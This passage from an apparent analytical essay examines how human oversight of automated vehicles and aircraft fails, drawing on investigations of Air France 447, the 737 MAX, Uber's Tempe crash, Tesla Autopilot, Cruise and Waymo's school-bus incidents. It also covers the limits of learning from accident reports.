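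The automation made the pilots' job harder in two ways. First, when reliable speed data was lost, they lost both the autopilot and the software protection that normally prevents a stall. Second, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated such low readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A run-time assurance program that relies on the same sensors as a learned controller could similarly fail along with it.

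The BEA also found that the co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable speed readings there. They had a clear alert and more than four minutes, far longer than any time budget in the driving experiments, but throughout that time they acted on a mistaken idea of what the aircraft was doing.

### The two 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS was conventional software that followed a fixed rule and relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes, that sensor gave a false reading.

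Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, about 12 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the switches on his control column, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Boeing had already told pilots that if MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down, they should cut power to the motor it used. The crew did this about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They apparently then restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

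In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised the assumptions behind MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted nose-down movement and promptly correct it. To check this, its engineers reproduced the movement in a simulator, but not the sensor failure that would cause it in flight. The test pilots therefore never faced the other effects of that failure, including a violently shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews had to find the cause while dealing with all of these at once.

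A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

Anyone testing the operator of a learned controller could make the same mistake. An experimenter who injects a sudden wrong turn of the wheel reproduces only the error the operator has to correct. If a faulty camera causes that error on the road, the operator may also face a frozen display, a false alert and a car that brakes for no visible reason.

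The NTSB didn't think the MCAS design fully explained the crash. It objected that Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, should also have said that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. Both criticisms can be right, because a well-prepared crew may be able to make a recovery that is still too difficult for a manufacturer to count on.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

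On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system and one operator in the driver's seat. Uber's developers relied partly on machine learning, but much of what went wrong resulted from rules they had chosen. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

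| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
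| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for a second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer left |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause to stop the car from braking violently for hazards that weren't there. The operator received no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then it couldn't, so the car didn't brake hard and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

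The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records show no such activity.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to start responding. The lower figure starts when the car came out of a bend, 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. It would then have reached Herzberg in 3.9 seconds, and needed 2.1 seconds to stop. The board appears to have subtracted one from the other, which is slightly too strict, because a braking car also takes longer to reach the pedestrian. With the time budget formula from the takeover experiments, the operator would have had

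(74 − 21) / 19.7 = 2.7 seconds,

where 21 metres is the braking distance and 19.7 metres per second is the car's speed.

That makes a successful takeover likely but not certain. The attentive Volvo drivers on the test track had about 1.7 seconds to avoid a rubbish bag, and more than a quarter of them hit it. Uber also expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so even a careful operator had reason to wait to see whether the car would brake.

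Braking late would still have helped, because Herzberg was moving out of the car's path. Volvo simulated the crash with its standard emergency braking switched on. With braking 1.4 seconds before impact, the car missed her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British research centre also found that an ordinary XC90 either avoided a crash dummy in similar conditions or slowed down considerably. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's own.

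A warning might have helped the operator too. About 19 minutes earlier, the car had alerted her that the software was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. If the software had alerted her when it first detected Herzberg and she had responded as quickly, she would have had 2.6 seconds left, which was enough to stop. An alert when the software recognised the emergency would have come too late, so it would have had to warn her while it was still unsure what it had detected, which would have meant many false alarms.

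### What Uber had decided beforehand

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet. The change let the company run more cars, but the NTSB found that it also gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a second person who could watch the road and remind the operator to watch it.

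Operators were supposed to hold their hands just above the steering wheel and their foot above the brake. Supervisors could have checked this on video from cameras inside the cars, but they seldom did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who did look found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had recently received an award for her performance.

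The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car, and that Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision contributed. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is partly convincing. Drivers do check less when a car rarely fails, but she was streaming a show, which broke a rule she knew about, whereas laboratory participants who neglected a gauge were busy with other assigned tasks. Uber's mistake was to treat the rule as enough protection when it already knew that operators were breaking it.

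The criminal case dealt only with the operator. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she was listening to the show and looking at work messages on another phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The case fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only in part. The operator had no control over the missing alert, the disabled brakes or the empty seat beside her, but she could have chosen to watch the road.

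Uber later restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and limited its tests to 25 mph. The NTSB also asked the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require all companies to submit safety assessments that cover how they keep operators attentive. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* lists this recommendation among those for which the NTSB rated NHTSA's response unacceptable.

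### Hazards in plain view of Tesla drivers

Between 2021 and 2024, NHTSA investigated a much larger group of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. Autopilot used neural networks to interpret camera images, but its driving commands still came from hand-written code rather than an end-to-end network. Drivers had to watch the road the whole time they were using it.

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot began with crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. In 2022 the agency reported that, where video existed, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than a second before the first impact, so a driver who relied on this as the sign that it had failed had almost no time left to react.

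NHTSA then reviewed 956 reported crashes up to August 2023. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those. People in the takeover experiments usually needed less time than that, so slow reactions alone can't explain these crashes.

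NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely, and that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add alerts and checks through a software update. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the update was adequate.

These figures show that Autopilot drivers, like bored students in a simulator, can miss a visible hazard for 10 seconds. They don't show how often this happens, because the review doesn't count the hazards that drivers noticed and avoided.

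### Moving after an impact

When a car has no driver, someone or something else must decide whether it is safe to move after a collision. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as engineers had programmed it to do after such a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

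Engineering consultants hired by Cruise concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and checked before driving on. Cruise had remote staff, but the car didn't need their approval to pull over. It pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, which depends on its software correctly detecting what is around and under it. There was no driver at the wheel to prosecute, but Cruise later admitted filing a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

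A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had run out between two queuing vehicles. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her, then stopped almost immediately. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The girl reported minor injuries.

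No remote agent could have prevented that collision, because someone new to a scene needs seconds to understand it. But an agent can look for an injured person before a stationary car moves again, and has time to do so carefully, which the hazards in the takeover experiments did not allow.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Eleven days before the Santa Monica collision, another agent in Michigan had plenty of time to answer but answered incorrectly. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts.

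At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of a bus, extended. Texas law requires oncoming drivers on such a road to stop too. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to do so. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

A Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. The agent replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

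The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing traffic prompted the car to send the agent a query. The NTSB gives only the order of events, which fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. The same traffic could have misled the agent, since people often take other drivers' behaviour as a sign that it is safe to go. The NTSB hasn't said what the agent saw on the screen, how long they looked or why they answered "No".

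The agent in Austin answered a question wrongly, which was an error of judgement rather than a lapse of vigilance like those in Mackworth's clock test. The agent didn't have to find the bus or decide when to look, because the car had stopped and sent a question about the one fact that mattered. Shorter shifts or attention monitoring might still help if the agent was tired, but they are designed to prevent lapses of vigilance.

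There was also no deadline. A car waiting for a school bus loses perhaps a minute, so the agent could have looked again or asked a colleague. A wrong "Yes" would have cost that minute, whereas a wrong "No" could have cost a child's life. If p is the chance that the signals are active, C the harm of passing the bus when they are and w the cost of waiting when they aren't, the agent should answer "No" only if

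pC < (1 − p)w.

If passing wrongly is a thousand times as bad as waiting needlessly, an agent should let a car pass a bus only when the chance that passing is wrong is below about 0.1%. An agent who picks whichever answer seems more likely will let far too many cars pass. Waymo could guard against this by, for example, requiring a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a bus.

The car's ability to reject advice didn't help. The lane past the bus was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The legal reason to stay depended on the bus's signals, and the car was relying on the agent to determine whether they were active. To reject the agent's answer, it would have needed independent evidence of active signals that was reliable enough to override a person's answer.

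The car may have had such evidence, since it had stopped by itself and may only have been requesting confirmation. A stricter rule could keep a car stopped whenever an agent's answer is less cautious than the car's own assessment of the scene. But this would make agents less useful, since companies employ them partly to get overcautious cars moving again.

### The warnings before Austin

Waymo and its regulators had known about the school bus problem for months before the Austin incident. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after a car in Atlanta drove around a bus near children who were getting off.

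Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that its cars were already supposed to avoid blocking buses. The new release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on. Waymo finished installing a correction on 3,067 cars by 17 November.

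This is direct evidence that an update to one part of a driving system can change its behaviour somewhere else. The rule about blocking buses stayed the same, and someone who had watched the cars stop properly all summer would have had no reason to expect the change. Waymo doesn't say whether the new prediction method was learned. Koopman writes that he would expect end-to-end machine learning to have trouble with a rare situation that has its own rules, but he warns against guessing the cause before the NTSB reports.

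The correction addressed cars that decided on their own to drive on. On 12 January the car asked remote staff first, so that incident had at least one cause that the correction couldn't remove. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to explain the role of remote staff and the criteria they or the car use to decide whether to pass a stopped school bus.

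Waymo could also have prevented the incident more simply by not operating while children were getting on and off buses, as the Austin school district had asked. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA, asked whether the company would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its software changes were sufficient. The managers who kept the cars running at 7:55 on a school morning had weeks to decide and a list of 19 earlier violations, so they had much more time and information than the person who answered "No" to a single question.

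Later findings haven't established what went wrong. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026 because most of the violations it had identified came after the correction. The inquiry will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later violations. If NHTSA doesn't count agents' wrong answers separately from cars' wrong decisions, the total won't show which Waymo needs to fix.

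Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes an incident on 25 March. The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause for the January incident. Koopman expected its final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

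### Hindsight and unrecorded rescues

Once people know how an event ended, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people accounts of little-known historical events. Those he told about a particular outcome rated it more likely than the others did, and they were largely unaware that being told had influenced them.

Accident investigators also have difficulty judging when an operator who wasn't expecting a hazard would have noticed it. After the Tempe crash, a police officer drove the Uber car towards a colleague standing where Herzberg had been, and could see the colleague from 637 feet away. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there. The test showed that nothing hid a pedestrian from view, but it didn't show when an operator who expected an empty road would have noticed one.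 The NTSB sensibly used a shorter distance, based on where drivers normally look as they leave a bend. NHTSA's figures for visible hazards need similar caution, since a reviewer watching a crash video knows that something is about to appear.

Investigators also see only the dangerous moments that end in a crash. Suppose operators face 1,000 dangerous moments and prevent a crash in 950 of them. Investigators will receive the other 50, and human oversight will have failed in every one. If operators had prevented only 500 crashes, investigators would receive 500 cases, and oversight would still have failed in all of them. We can therefore learn from accident reports how oversight fails, but not how often it works.

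These investigations did record a few successful recoveries. The BEA examined 13 earlier flights in which airliners had lost reliable speed readings at high altitude. None crashed, and their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet unless the crew chose to descend. Compared with these flights, the Air France 447 crew seems to have responded unusually badly to a problem that crews usually survived. However, the BEA also found that many of the earlier crews hadn't followed the official procedure.

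The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same MCAS failure on its previous flight, the evening before it crashed. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew cut power to the motor and flew on to Jakarta. Their written report didn't mention the shaking control column or how they had stopped the nose from dropping, so the next crew didn't know about a technique that might have saved them. The off-duty pilot's help also supports the NTSB's criticism of Uber for removing the second operator.

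Uber listed 37 crashes and incidents for the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In one, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming car that had strayed into the test car's lane, and hit a parked car instead. The event wouldn't have been listed if the operator had avoided both cars. None of the 37 involved hitting a pedestrian, although operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks and the software made no provision for them. The list doesn't show how often the operators, the pedestrians or the software prevented such collisions.

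Outsiders have even less information about remote staff. Senator Markey's office could not find out how often they intervene, so the public knows about the Austin agent's wrong answer but not how many correct answers agents have given. Whether a wrong answer becomes public also depends on who is recording. Koopman points out that most of the school bus reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that film passing traffic, while reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses.

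Lapses that do no harm go unnoticed, which makes oversight look better than it is. About 23 minutes before her car hit Herzberg, the Uber operator drove along the same stretch of road and looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. At 45 mph, a car travels more than 500 metres in that time. Nobody was crossing, and if the second lap had also ended without a crash, Uber would probably never have watched the video.
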